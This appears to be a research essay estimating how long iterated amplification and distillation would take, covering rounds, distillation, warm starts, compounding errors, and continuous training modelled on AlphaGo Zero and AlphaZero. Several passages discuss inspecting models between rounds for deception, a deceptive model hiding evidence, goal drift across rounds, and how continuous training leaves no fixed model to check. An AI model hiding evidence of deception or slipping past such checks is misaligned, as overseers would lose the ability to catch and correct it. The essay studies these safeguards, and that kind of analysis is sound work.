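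Nobody could come close to 2.4 hours in practice. Even if every GPU worked as fast as the ones that trained Llama 3, the run would need more than five million of them, and at this speed they would be idle most of the time. The simplified network also leaves out some of the work in each step, such as the computation a language model uses to relate words to one another. The 9 microseconds are optimistic for a very large cluster, since Meta reports network delays of up to tens of microseconds.

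Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also assume that no GPU ever fails. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and a single failed GPU could force the whole job to restart. If failures rose in proportion to the number of GPUs, a cluster of five million would be interrupted about every half minute. Finally, the floor covers only the run itself, not the work of preparing the data or trying out settings on smaller models. It is useful for comparison with other floors that rest on the same assumptions.

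### What a round has to wait for

A round's floor on unlimited machines has three parts:

floor = generation + distillation + checking

Generation takes as long as the slowest amplified answer, and distillation takes as long as its optimizer steps, which run one after another. Checking is whatever the developer does before letting the new model help produce the next answers.

Suppose each round distills on 80 billion tokens, 1% of the pretraining data, with the same model and batch size as before. This requires 20,000 steps, which take 86 seconds at 4.3 milliseconds each. Actual finetuning often uses fewer steps. Meta used 8,500 to 9,000 when it finetuned its largest Llama 3 models. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes training a DeepSeek-V4 model on 50,000 self-distilled examples in 800 steps. On unlimited machines, the weight updates in either case would take less than a minute.

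If an amplified answer takes ten three-minute model calls, each of which depends on the result of the previous one, generation takes half an hour, about twenty times as long as distillation. Three minutes is plausible because language models normally write one token at a time, and each token must pass through all the layers. With the same 9-microsecond latency, a 120-layer model needs at least 2.2 milliseconds per token even on ideal hardware, so it can write at most about 83,000 tokens in three minutes. If people have to write or correct some of the answers, generation may take days or weeks, and only adding more people can shorten it.

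Ten rounds of this kind would take at least 5.2 hours without checks, about twice the minimum for the pretraining run. Generation takes nearly all of that time, so spending more on GPUs for distillation would hardly help. An amplification scheme with five dependent calls instead of ten would cut the total by almost half.

On a real cluster, the rounds would take longer but the proportions would be less extreme. At Llama 3's speed, distilling on 80 billion tokens takes about 8 hours on 16,384 GPUs. If each of the ten calls writes as many tokens as the final answer, generation takes about 27 hours, since running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it. Ten rounds would then take about 15 days, compared with 34 for pretraining. More machines could share almost all of this work, so a developer with a cluster of this size would notice how much compute the rounds need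 long before noticing their serial dependence.

The 86 seconds may also be too low because a run with a hundredth of the data needs more than a hundredth of the steps if the best batch size shrinks with the amount of data. By Schaipp's rule, the best batch size for 80 billion tokens is only about 1 million tokens, so the run would need 80,000 steps and take at least almost 6 minutes. Ten rounds would have 3.7 times as many steps in total as a single run on all 800 billion tokens, so splitting training into rounds can lengthen the chain of optimizer steps even without counting the waiting between rounds. However, Schaipp fitted the rule to pretraining, and a model that already knows a lot may respond differently to large batches. Even at 6 minutes, distillation would take much less time than generation.

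### Checking the model before the next round

Some safety proposals put a check between rounds. In the version of iterated amplification that Hubinger analyzed, the developer periodically updates the model inside the amplified system, which changes the target that M, the model in training, has to imitate. At each update, the amplified system inspects M for signs that it is deceptive or could cause a catastrophe. The human in that system can use tools that reveal some of what happens inside M, and can search for inputs that make it misbehave.

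The next round's targets should come only from a model that has passed this check, so generation has to wait until the inspection is over, even if the GPUs are idle. The order also matters for safety because, Hubinger argues, it guarantees an overseer at least as strong as any target the model has learned to imitate. He also thinks the checks must be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appears, because a model that is already deceptive might start to hide the evidence. A developer therefore can't save time by making ten updates and checking only the last.

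Hubinger gives no duration for the check, and its length could decide the comparison. Automated tests run in parallel might add minutes to a round, but if a team of people needs a day to study each model, the checks add at least ten days to ten rounds, however large the cluster is.

The model may also fail, as Hubinger feared, for example if training produces networks that nobody can understand well enough to approve. If failures are partly due to chance, a developer with spare hardware could train several versions at once and inspect them all, so that one failure would not necessarily require another round. This would not help if every version failed for the same reason.

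Another proposal in the same paper trains M directly on the overseer's assessments, as well as on the answers M has to imitate. This could remove the pause between rounds, but the overseer would have to make many more assessments during distillation, and a slow assessment would delay the optimizer steps that depend on it.

### Starting from old weights or new ones

The distillation estimate assumed a *warm start*, in which each round continues from the previous round's weights. A developer could instead restart each round from the original pretrained weights or train a new model from scratch. With either alternative, the new model may have to relearn the answers from all earlier rounds. Suppose it does, so that the tenth round trains on ten sets of 80 billion tokens. The following illustration compares the training in ten rounds, excluding generation and checks.

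| Starting point of each round | Tokens trained on in ten rounds | Latency floor | Time at Llama 3's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous round's weights | 0.8 trillion | 14 minutes | 3.4 days |
| Original pretrained weights | 4.4 trillion | 79 minutes | 19 days |
| New model from scratch | 84.4 trillion | 25 hours | 358 days |

The first two options also need one initial pretraining run of 34 days, which the third already includes. A warm start takes about five weeks, going back to the pretrained weights takes about seven or eight weeks, and training from scratch takes about a year. Meta seems to have gone back to the pretrained weights in the successive finetuning rounds of Llama 3, since its report describes finetuning pretrained checkpoints (saved copies of the weights).

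Warm starts would not be worth the time they save if they made the model worse at learning, and some experiments on smaller networks suggest they can. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2020) trained image classifiers on part of a dataset and then on all of it. These did worse on new images than classifiers trained on the whole dataset from scratch, although both fitted the training data about equally well. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually lost the ability to learn new ones. Resetting a small share of little-used units during training largely prevented this.

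Large language models do cope with several changes in their training. Meta took six stages to extend the length of text that Llama 3 could handle, training the same weights throughout and moving on only when the model's performance on short texts had fully recovered. But the data was still ordinary text, and a recovered score doesn't show that the model can learn the next task as fast as a new model would. On this evidence, ten warm starts seem a reasonable risk, but a thousand would be much harder to justify without a direct test or an occasional return to the pretrained weights.

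A developer who distrusts warm starts can still avoid a full pretraining run in every round. Ordinary pretraining text does not depend on the amplified answers, so the developer can pretrain once, keep a copy of the weights, and start each round from that copy. If the rounds need models of different sizes, the developer can pretrain them all in parallel before the first round. A round has to wait for new pretraining only if the amplified answers must be in the training data from the beginning, or if the developer chooses the next model's design after seeing the previous model.

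## How many rounds are needed, and how compute can reduce the number

The estimates so far assumed ten rounds. The actual number depends on how deep the problem is and how much progress each round makes, and a developer has some control over both.

*Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019), a post first published in 2016, defines reachability in a way that lets us count rounds. The definition covers policies that a developer can run efficiently, such as those that fit in a ten-layer neural network. For any such policy A, A⁺ is what someone can produce by calling A many times within a time limit. A policy C is *reachable* from A if a chain of efficient policies leads from A to C, and each one is no better than the amplified version of the one before. The minimum number of rounds is the number of steps in the shortest chain. That chain may be hard to find because, as a commenter on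 the post points out, a policy that is worse on its own may amplify better.

Some policies can't be reached by any number of rounds. The post imagines a person whose brain stores a random function of bit strings, which she can evaluate only by listening to a string at one bit per second. If each amplification step lasts N seconds, getting her answer for a string of N + 1 bits requires a longer step, however many rounds are run.

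Levels are easier to count in most of the toy tasks from 2018, because each question leads to questions one level down. The number of levels still depends on how H splits the question. In permutation powering, H halves the power, so five levels cover every power up to 63. If H had removed one application of σ at a time, the same powers would have needed 62 levels. Christiano and colleagues did use a one-step-at-a-time split for finding the shortest route through a network. H asks for the first stop on the route and then for the distance from there, so a route with 20 links takes about 20 levels. A better way of splitting a problem, if someone can find one, can therefore save more rounds than any amount of hardware.

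### Trading calls for rounds

For a given way of splitting questions, a developer can reduce the number of rounds by expanding several levels of subquestions in each round. For example, suppose that every question splits into four subquestions, that twelve levels separate the hardest questions from those the starting model can already answer, and that distillation is perfect.

If each round covers one level, a training example takes five calls to the model. One call splits the question and combines the answers, and the other four answer the subquestions. Covering three levels in one round takes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 calls per example, and covering all twelve takes about 22 million.

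The last two columns of the table give the estimated calendar time if the subquestions can run in parallel. They use the previous section's figures for a 400-billion-parameter model at Llama 3's speed. Each round takes about 8 hours for distillation on 16,384 GPUs, plus about 2.7 hours for each call per example and one day for a check.

| Levels per round | Rounds | Calls per training example | Days on 16,384 GPUs | Days on 163,840 GPUs |
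|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5 | 23 | 13 |
| 2 | 6 | 21 | 22 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 85 | 44 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 341 | 120 | 15 |
| 12 | 1 | 22 million | 2.5 million | 250,000 |

Cutting the number of rounds from twelve to six multiplies the calls per example by about four, and cutting it from six to three multiplies them by another sixteen. The number of levels a round can cover grows only with the logarithm of the number of calls, much as the number of layers an agent could explore in the maze grew with the logarithm of the number of trajectories.

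On the smaller cluster, merging rounds saves almost no time. Six rounds take a day less than twelve, and four take nearly twice as long because the extra calls add more time than the skipped checks save. On the larger cluster, six rounds take a little over half as long as twelve. Extra compute can therefore reduce the delay from serial rounds, but only up to a point, and merging more than two or three levels is worthwhile only on a very large cluster. The table somewhat overstates the extra compute that merging needs, since a three-level expansion also answers 20 intermediate questions, and those answers can serve as training examples.

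Christiano has made a related point about rounds, in the discussion under *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, a 2018 critique by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A commenter objected that simulating creative insight by brute-force search would give up on being competitive on speed. Christiano replied that the efficiency of amplification doesn't directly have much effect on the efficiency of training. It does affect the number of rounds, he wrote, but he thought that the pace of training probably depends mostly on how well the underlying model can learn new things. (The writer of the reply refers to the example of the random function as his own, which identifies him as Christiano.)

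If he is right, merging rounds saves less time than it seems to, because the table assumes that distillation takes 8 hours whether the model learns one level or four. If each level needs its own 8 hours, every row includes the same four days of distillation on the smaller cluster, and merging saves only the time spent on checks and other pauses.

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues compared iterated amplification with ordinary supervised learning on the correct answers. Supervised learning had correct targets for every level from the start, so it never had to wait for a lower level to be learned. Iterated amplification still needed only modestly more training steps, which suggests that most of the time went into learning the tasks. But in these experiments a program split questions into subquestions almost instantly, and nobody stopped to inspect the model. When an amplified answer takes half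 an hour or an inspection takes a day, the speed of learning may no longer be the main limit.

### When subquestions have to wait for one another

The times in the table depend on answering the subquestions in parallel. This is possible in one of the toy tasks, where H adds up the values of a function over all strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*0, and each star can be 0 or 1. H replaces the first star with 0 in one subquestion and with 1 in the other, and neither subquestion needs the other's answer. In permutation powering, however, the second call starts from the item the first returned. Christiano and colleagues regard being able to run copies of the model one after another as an advantage over teams of people, because many tasks may be inherently hard to do in parallel.

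Suppose each call in the question tree takes one second. If the subquestions are independent, the full twelve-level tree takes about 13 seconds with unlimited machines, because it is only 13 calls deep. If each subquestion depends on the previous answer, the 4¹² (16.8 million) questions at the bottom level must be answered one at a time. That takes 194 days on any number of machines, not counting the time to split questions and combine answers higher up.

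Distillation greatly shortens this chain. With one level per round, an amplified answer needs only four dependent subanswers, because the model has already learned to give each one in a second, however long the original calculation was. Twelve rounds then contain 48 seconds of dependent subanswers, plus the time for distillation and checks. In this example, training without the rounds would be far slower.

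The best number of rounds depends on how long each round takes apart from answering questions. The next table gives the minimum total time with unlimited machines, still counting only the bottom-level answers. One column adds 86 seconds to each round for distillation, as calculated in the previous section, and the other adds a day, mostly for checking.

| Levels per round | Rounds | Time for one amplified answer | Total with 86 seconds added per round | Total with one day added per round |
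|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 seconds | 18 minutes | 12 days |
| 2 | 6 | 16 seconds | 10 minutes | 6 days |
| 3 | 4 | 64 seconds | 10 minutes | 4 days |
| 4 | 3 | 4 minutes | 17 minutes | 3 days |
| 6 | 2 | 68 minutes | 2.3 hours | 2.1 days |
| 12 | 1 | 194 days | 194 days | 195 days |

The longer the pause between rounds, the more time is worth spending on each amplified answer. When the checks between rounds take a day, the best plan is two rounds of six levels each. *Capability amplification* uses a similar ratio in its main example, allowing a day to amplify a model that answers in one second. A day is enough to run eight levels of this tree in strict sequence, so twelve levels would take two rounds.

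Permutation powering has the same pattern on a smaller scale. Applying σ one step at a time takes up to 63 dependent steps. Doubling takes five rounds of at most three dependent steps each, or 15 in total. The saving is trivial for 64 items but grows quickly with the power. Doubling reaches powers of about a billion in 29 rounds, with at most 87 dependent steps. If each step were a one-second model call, applying σ a billion times in sequence would take more than 30 years.

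Distillation can absorb a long chain quickly because a language model can train on a finished text all at once. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model with 96 layers and a text of 32,768 tokens. In training, the model processes all the tokens together in 96 steps, one for each layer. To write the same text, it must produce one token at a time, which takes 3,145,728 steps. The developer therefore waits for the long calculation only while generating the training data. This works only if the new model can learn to give the answers directly, which no amount of training can guarantee for long calculations.

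The number of levels also depends on how much a single call can do. In the tree, a model that can do 16 times as much work per call needs two fewer levels. In the comments on Yudkowsky's critique, Christiano asked a skeptical commenter whether 100,000 scientists thinking for a week each, one after another, could really not match one scientist thinking for a year. The commenter thought they plausibly could. He was much more doubtful that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, since no individual would have time to absorb what the others had found. If he is right, some tasks may stay out of reach of very short calls however many rounds a developer runs. Since 100,000 weeks in a row come to about 1,900 years, even the version that both found plausible would need models that work much faster than people.

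### An exchange rate from the game of Hex

In the question tree, extra computation in a round is assumed to add a known number of levels. The closest measurement of this effect comes from Hex, the board game that Anthony and colleagues used for Expert Iteration. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 Hex players with AlphaZero, a close relative of Expert Iteration in which the network learns from games against itself. Jones calls this an amplification process.

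All the players trained with searches of 64 nodes, where a node is roughly one position examined. Jones then tested copies saved at different points in training on a 9×9 board, using searches of 1 to 512 nodes. A player trained with ten times as much compute played equally well with about one fifteenth as much search. This tradeoff held down to searches of a single node.

Conversely, 15 times as much search makes a player as strong as one trained with ten times as much compute. This surprised Jones, who had expected play to take much less compute than training. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve the network's play across all positions.

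The result suggests that, in amplify-and-distill training, a larger search can supply targets as good as the play of a much more thoroughly trained network. If the exchange rate held from 1 to 512 nodes, the largest search would improve play as much as using about 200 times the training compute. A network trained on such targets might need far fewer rounds.

However, Jones didn't test whether it would. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which fits curves to some of his data, points out that he kept the search at 64 nodes throughout training and varied it only during play. A network trained on 512-node searches might learn in fewer rounds, or it might be unable to reproduce their moves without searching. Jones also increased training compute partly by using larger networks, so ten times as much training compute doesn't mean ten times as many rounds.

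Even for board games, Jones's numbers may not be typical. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) trained AlphaZero players on Connect Four and Pentago and found that playing strength rose significantly more slowly with training compute than in his data. Using the factor of 15 for anything but small-board Hex would be risky. The more general finding, that search can replace a large amount of training, seems safer.

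Recent work on language models studies similar trade-offs, though none of it measures the number of rounds. The closest equivalent to Jones's exchange rate comes from *There Is No Free Loop* (2026), which tested "looping", or running a model's input through some of its layers more than once. The experimenters trained a looped model on a certain number of tokens, then asked how many tokens an otherwise identical model without the loop would need to match it. At 0.15 billion tokens, the ordinary model needed only 0.90 times as many, so looping hurt performance. The ratio rose to 1.10 at 1.5 billion tokens and 1.18 at 5 billion. Looping multiplied the compute used in training by between 1.16 and 1.25, depending on the counting method, so even at 5 billion tokens the two models needed about the same compute to perform equally well. Because the exchange rate changed a good deal during training,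 it is unsafe to assume that an early measurement will hold later.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyzes a simplified mathematical model in which a system generates several candidate answers and a reward model picks one. Generating more candidates is a better use of compute than more training if the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. This weakens the case for merging rounds, because the tasks that need many rounds are likely to be the hard ones.

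The decision also affects which model to train. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) uses scaling laws that cover both training and repeated sampling, and finds that a developer who plans to take many samples should train a smaller model on much more data than usual. This applies to an amplifier that makes 85 calls per example. But a small model may be worse at learning the amplified answers, and the scaling laws don't cover distillation.

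### Errors that build up over the rounds

The question tree assumed perfect distillation, which was its most generous assumption. In practice, a round's net gain is what amplification adds minus what distillation loses. Suppose a developer needs 12 units of improvement, amplification adds 3 per round and distillation loses 2. The net gain is 1 per round, so the developer needs 12 rounds. If extra compute doubles the amplifier's gain to 6 and the loss stays the same, the net gain rises to 4, and 3 rounds are enough. When distillation loses a lot, a stronger amplifier can therefore reduce the number of rounds by a larger factor than it increases the gain from amplification. But the loss may also grow, since bigger improvements are probably harder to learn.

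Mistakes can also pass from one round to the next. In Christiano and colleagues' permutation powering experiment, accuracy fell slightly with each level. The model was always less accurate than the amplified system it was learning to imitate. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on each level than the model was on the level below, because it needed several correct subanswers to get an answer right.

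In a deep tree, even a tiny error rate could make most final answers wrong. Suppose the starting model and the splitting of questions are perfect, but a distilled model gets one answer in a million wrong at random, and one wrong subanswer makes the final answer wrong. With one level per round, each final answer depends on 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4¹¹, or about 5.6 million, distilled answers and has only about a 0.4% chance of being right. With three levels per round, it depends on about 266,000, and the chance rises to 77%. With six levels per round, it depends on about 4,100, and the chance is 99.6%.

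This is probably too pessimistic for real tasks, where one bad subanswer often does little harm and a later step may correct it. In the 2018 experiments, H returned a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive, so some mistakes didn't become confident wrong targets. Accuracy dropped only slightly from level to level, and iterated amplification still solved all five tasks. But those tasks had fewer levels than designing a transit system might need, and their answers were easy to check. Where nobody knows the right answer, a developer might not notice that accuracy was falling until many rounds later.

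Yudkowsky worried about a more dangerous kind of error. In his critique, a model imperfectly imitates a group of models that are themselves imperfect imitations of people. He would consider the method promising only if, among other conditions, the people's good intentions survived this repeated copying. Christiano agreed that imperfect imitations would "mess up all over the place", but he aims to arrange training so that a loss of competence doesn't cause a loss of alignment. If he succeeds, compounding errors mainly reduce ability, and a developer can compensate with more compute. Otherwise, every extra round is another opportunity for the model's goals to drift, and merging rounds would also leave fewer points at which to check for drift.

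A developer can also use compute to improve accuracy instead of adding depth, for example by asking each subquestion three times and taking the majority answer. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the improvement would usually be smaller. Splitting the question in three different ways would make the answers more independent, if the question has three good splits.

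## Overlapping the rounds by training continuously

The calculations so far mostly assumed that one round ends before the next begins, but a developer doesn't have to train that way. Christiano and colleagues amplified and distilled concurrently throughout training, without ever replacing one model with another. If this removes the dependence between rounds, the objection from calendar time fails, but a weaker form of it survives if only the waiting at barriers is removed.

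### Four processes at once

The 2018 program runs four processes at the same time:

1. Pick a question and let H, the expert, answer it with help from X. Record every subquestion, every subanswer and the final answer.
2. Train H′ on these records to predict what H would ask or answer next.
3. Pick another question, let H′ answer it with help from X, and store the question with its answer.
4. Train X on the stored pairs of questions and answers.

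The third process produces the targets for the fourth, and the targets improve because X improves. In permutation powering, the questions come from all five levels from the beginning. At first only the targets for squares and cubes are reliable, and those for the other four levels, which make up about four fifths of the questions, are mostly useless. Once X has learned squares and cubes, the targets for powers 4–7 start to become correct, without anyone having to start a second round. The program trains on each pair about ten times and then drops it, so the bad early targets gradually disappear.

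Some of the early computation is therefore wasted on answers that will soon change, but neither the trainer nor the workers that generate data have to wait for a round to finish.

### What the 2018 experiment found

The table lists the five toy tasks and how often Christiano and colleagues had to call the program that stood in for H during training.

| Task | Question for X | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
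| Permutation powering | Which item do k applications of σ lead to? | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of this variable, given 64 assignments? | 6,000 |
| Union find | Each tree in a forest has one labeled vertex. Which label belongs to the tree that contains x? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network of one-way links? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of f add up to over all strings that match this pattern? | 10,000 |

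Iterated amplification had "at worst a modest slowdown" in training steps compared with the baseline of supervised learning on the correct answers. Computation per question doubled because producing one answer took 3 to 10 calls to X and H′, and those calls used about as much computation as training on that answer ten times. The parallel worker kept the extra computation from adding wall-clock time.

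Training took surprisingly few calls to H. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, over a thousand times the number of calls to H on any task. If H were a person who took a minute per call, 24,000 calls would take 400 hours, or a week's work for ten people. They couldn't do it all in advance, though, because H′ needs new examples as X changes. Christiano and colleagues also expect realistic tasks to need many more calls.

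The tasks are easier than the ones the method is for, partly because a program can compute the right answers. The experimenters could also start with a set of questions that already covered all the subquestions H would ask, while the designer of a real system would have to work out such a set. And X learned by imitating answers, but Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would instead train X to maximize a reward derived from the amplified system.

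Both methods used a curriculum, because even supervised learning was too slow without one. Training began with problems of size 8, and the program increased the size, up to 64, whenever X predicted at least 85% of its targets correctly. Because the supervised baseline also went through stages, the comparison may have hidden part of the delay from amplification. For instance, X may have learned all five levels of permutation powering on small sets and then applied the skill to larger ones. We can't tell from this experiment how amplification would compare with a baseline that had no stages.

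### Deeper levels still come later

For permutation powering, Christiano and colleagues plotted the accuracy on each level separately. The curves rise one after another, starting with squares and cubes and ending with powers 32–63. This order doesn't prove that the upper levels depended on the lower ones, because high powers might take longer to learn even from correct answers, and the plot has no supervised learning curves for comparison. But H builds its answer for a high power out of X's answers for lower ones, so the upper levels must still have depended on the lower ones under continuous training.

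The experimenters even added a delay on purpose, by having subquestions answered by a copy of X whose weights are averaged over about 1,000 batches, rather than by the newest version. In the usual form of such averaging, each batch moves the copy's weights a thousandth of the way towards the current weights. If X suddenly improved, the copy would move about 63% of the way to the new weights in the next 1,000 batches.

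The delay is meant to keep training stable. If the newest X answered the subquestions, one bad update could immediately spoil the targets for later updates. Q-learning, an older reinforcement learning method in which a network also learns from its own predictions, often uses a delayed copy called a target network for the same reason. In early experiments, Christiano and colleagues found that averaging seemed to make training more stable and did not noticeably slow it down.

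That is plausible because the runs took 100,000 to 200,000 batches. Permutation powering has four transitions between levels, so a delay of 1,000 batches at each adds about 4,000 batches, or 2–4% of the run.

### A minimum time for any number of levels

The same reasoning gives a lower limit for other tasks. Let tᵢ be the moment when X first answers questions on level i well enough to provide useful targets for level i + 1. Several things then have to happen in order before X can do the same for the next level:

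1. The copy of X that answers subquestions has to acquire the new ability.
2. The amplified system has to produce some answers with it.
3. X has to take enough optimizer steps to learn from those answers.

Let ℓ, the *lag*, be the shortest time this can take. Then tᵢ₊₁ is at least tᵢ + ℓ. If the first level also takes at least ℓ, adding up the lags over d levels gives

t_d ≥ d × ℓ.

This has the same form as the limit for strict rounds, R × m, but ℓ can be much shorter than m because the lag lasts only until X is good enough to be useful on the next level, whereas a strict round lasts until the slowest answer has arrived and X has finished training.

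Suppose that ten rounds each take 8 hours, and that X is ready to help with the next level after the first 2. Running the rounds strictly one after another takes 80 hours. If each round starts as soon as X is ready, a new one begins every 2 hours and the last finishes after 26 hours, provided the developer has enough machines to run four rounds at once. More machines might speed up the work inside a round, but as long as the 2-hour lag remains, ten levels need at least 20 hours.

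Overlapping the rounds saves much less time when a single slow answer accounts for most of the lag. In the earlier example with unlimited machines, an amplified answer took half an hour, distillation took 86 seconds, and ten rounds took 5.2 hours. Overlapping the rounds could save at most the ten distillations, about 14 minutes, because the first answer on each new level would still take half an hour. It also saves little on a cluster that has no idle machine time to fill.

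The limit assumes that X can't skip a level. But neural networks generalize, so a model that has learned powers up to 15 might get some higher ones right before it sees a correct target for them. Christiano and colleagues expect the trained X to solve problems in ways that generally don't mirror how H splits them. So d should count only the levels that X cannot reach by generalizing, and nobody knows how many those would be for real tasks.

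Christiano's comment that iteration takes exactly as long as ordinary training is therefore roughly right if d × ℓ is small compared with the time X needs to learn the material anyway. If averaging were the only source of lag in the 2018 runs, a task would need 100 to 200 levels for the lag to fill a whole run, and permutation powering has five. The comment would be wrong for a task with hundreds of levels, or for one with a dozen levels and a lag of several days.

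### Many small rounds against a few large ones

Anthony and colleagues tested how the size of a round affects Expert Iteration. They trained three versions on Hex, all starting from the same network, which had already learned to imitate a plain tree search:

- The batch version ran three rounds. Each used a new dataset of 243,000 expert moves and threw away the previous one.
- One online version added only 24,300 moves per round and trained on the latest 243,000.
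- Another online version kept all its data and let the dataset grow by 10% per round.

Both online versions substantially outperformed the batch version, and the one that kept all its data seemed slightly stronger than the one with the fixed-size buffer. The online versions did better because the apprentice can learn from new moves sooner, which improves the expert sooner, so better moves enter the dataset.

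The online versions therefore did better by running more rounds, each dependent on the one before. Three batch rounds use 729,000 expert moves, and the buffer version runs 30 rounds with the same number. When generating data takes most of the compute, as it did here, short rounds make better use of the data.

This result may not hold for calendar time, because Anthony and colleagues measured progress by the number of network evaluations, not by days. Each search took about 0.3 seconds, and the searches for a round can all run in parallel, so with unlimited machines most of the time would go into training the networks. Three trainings in a row would then probably finish well before thirty, though they might produce a weaker player. A developer with few machines should prefer the online version, but one with a huge cluster would have to choose between finishing sooner and getting a stronger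 player.

### AlphaGo Zero's gate and how AlphaZero dropped it

AlphaGo Zero ran three processes in parallel, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The first trained the network on 64 GPU workers and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The second tested each checkpoint in 400 games against the best network so far. The third generated training data by having the best network play against itself. A checkpoint replaced the best network only if it won more than 55% of its test games.

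Training did not pause for the gate. In a three-day run of 700,000 steps, a new checkpoint appeared about every six minutes. While each one played its test games, the trainer kept using games from the best network so far. When a checkpoint failed, the data did not improve, but no machines sat idle as a result.

AlphaZero, the successor that also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess), has no gate, so the newest network always generates the games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) write in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero updates its network continually "rather than waiting for an iteration to complete". AlphaGo Zero did not pause between iterations, though, and only its switch to a new data-generating network had to wait.

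| Run | Optimizer steps | Games of self-play | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 700,000 | 4.9 million | 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 3.1 million | 29 million | 40 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 700,000 | 44 million | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 700,000 | 24 million | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 700,000 | 21 million | 34 hours |

The AlphaZero figures come from the 2017 preprint. Each of these runs used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, to play the games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network on those games. After 34 hours of training, AlphaZero won 60 out of 100 games of Go against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

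It is unclear whether the missing gate explains the shorter training time, because too much else changed. AlphaZero searched half as many simulated continuations per move in training (800 instead of 1,600), trained on twice as many positions per step, and had more than four times as many games to learn from. The comparison does show that a program of this kind can do without a gate. Anthony and colleagues also found gate tests unnecessary in Hex, where the tests would have taken up far too much of their short runs.

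In the final version of the AlphaZero paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that the Go run took 13 days for 700,000 steps, about nine times as long as in the earlier version. They used 16 TPUs for training instead of 64, but that can't fully explain the difference, because chess and shogi still took 9 and 12 hours. Since both Go runs had the same number of optimizer steps, the slower one took far longer than the minimum time set by its chain of steps.

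The dependence between games and training didn't determine how long training took either. At the preprint's 200 milliseconds per move, a game of 200 moves takes 40 seconds. If the lag were no longer than one game, 34 hours would fit about 3,000 consecutive rounds of playing and learning. Board games are a very favorable case for overlap, since the amplified answers arrive quickly and the rules determine who won.

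### Old data and moving targets

One drawback of continuous training is that the model learns partly from data that its older versions generated. The *staleness* of a piece of data is the number of times the model has been updated since generating it. AlphaGo Zero drew its training positions from the latest 500,000 games. If it generated games at a steady rate during the three-day run, the oldest of these were about seven hours, or 71,000 optimizer steps, old.

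In Hex, Anthony and colleagues found that later apprentices comfortably beat the experts from earlier in training. An old expert move can therefore be worse than the move the current apprentice would choose without any search. When a dataset grows by 10% per round, about half of it is eventually more than seven rounds old. Yet the version that kept all its data did at least as well as the one that discarded old moves, apparently because the larger dataset made up for its age. Old data may do more harm when training language models, and measurements of this are in the next section.

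A second problem is instability, since a model that supplies its own targets can reinforce its own mistakes. *Results*, the run log of the Go program Minigo, describes one way this could happen. Minigo is a reproduction of AlphaGo Zero that, like AlphaZero, used new networks without testing them first. To save computation, the program resigns games that look lost. If it resigns too early, the training data contain too many premature defeats, the next network predicts losses more readily, and the program resigns earlier still. Minigo's programmers guarded against this by disabling resignation in a fraction of the games.

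In one run, progress stalled soon after the programmers lowered the learning rate, and the network's predictions of who would win eventually became worse than chance on games it had not trained on. A later run produced 865 networks from 22 million games in about two weeks, with large swings in strength from one network to the next. The missing gate may not have contributed to these problems, since the programmers also found badly shuffled data, faulty normalization and mistaken learning rates. More than once, it helped to go back to a network saved before the trouble started and resume training from there.

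Amplification has some built-in protection against runaway errors. In the 2018 tasks, H answers the simplest questions correctly without asking X, so the targets for the lowest level stay correct even if X deteriorates. X can then relearn that level and each one above it, but it has to go through them in the same order as before, with a lag at each. If H is a human expert, even the targets for the lowest level are only as reliable as that person.

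### No fixed model to inspect

The most serious safety drawback of continuous training is that it leaves no natural point for the check that Hubinger wanted at each change of target. With averaged weights, the target changes slightly after every batch, so a run of 150,000 batches has 150,000 changes, too many for people to inspect. If an inspection takes a day, the inspected model is no longer producing the targets by the time people approve it.

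A developer could respond by freezing a copy of the model at intervals and letting only approved copies answer subquestions. AlphaGo Zero already had this structure, using 400 test games to decide whether to approve each copy, and a developer would only have to replace those games with a safety inspection. Training continues during the inspection, using targets from the last approved copy.

This keeps the machines busy, but it adds the inspection time back to the lag. Suppose the developer freezes a copy every f hours and inspects it for c hours. If X acquires an ability just after one copy is frozen, nearly f hours pass before the next copy, and another c hours before that copy is approved. Several teams could inspect successive copies in parallel, which would make it practical to reduce f but wouldn't reduce c.

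In the twelve-level example from the previous section, each strict round took 21.5 hours of computation on 16,384 GPUs and a day of inspection, so twelve rounds took 23 days. Suppose half of a round's computation is enough to produce a copy that can help with the next level, and the GPUs do the other half during the inspection. Each level then takes about 35 hours, and the whole run takes a little over 17 days. With unlimited machines it would still take at least 12 days, because each inspection has to wait for the one before. Without any inspections, the same computation would take 11 days on the original cluster.

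A bolder developer could let a copy produce targets before its inspection is finished, and go back to the last approved copy if that copy fails. As long as every copy passes, the inspections add almost no calendar time except at the very end. If a copy fails, the developer loses the training done since it was frozen, which is about a day's worth if inspections take a day.

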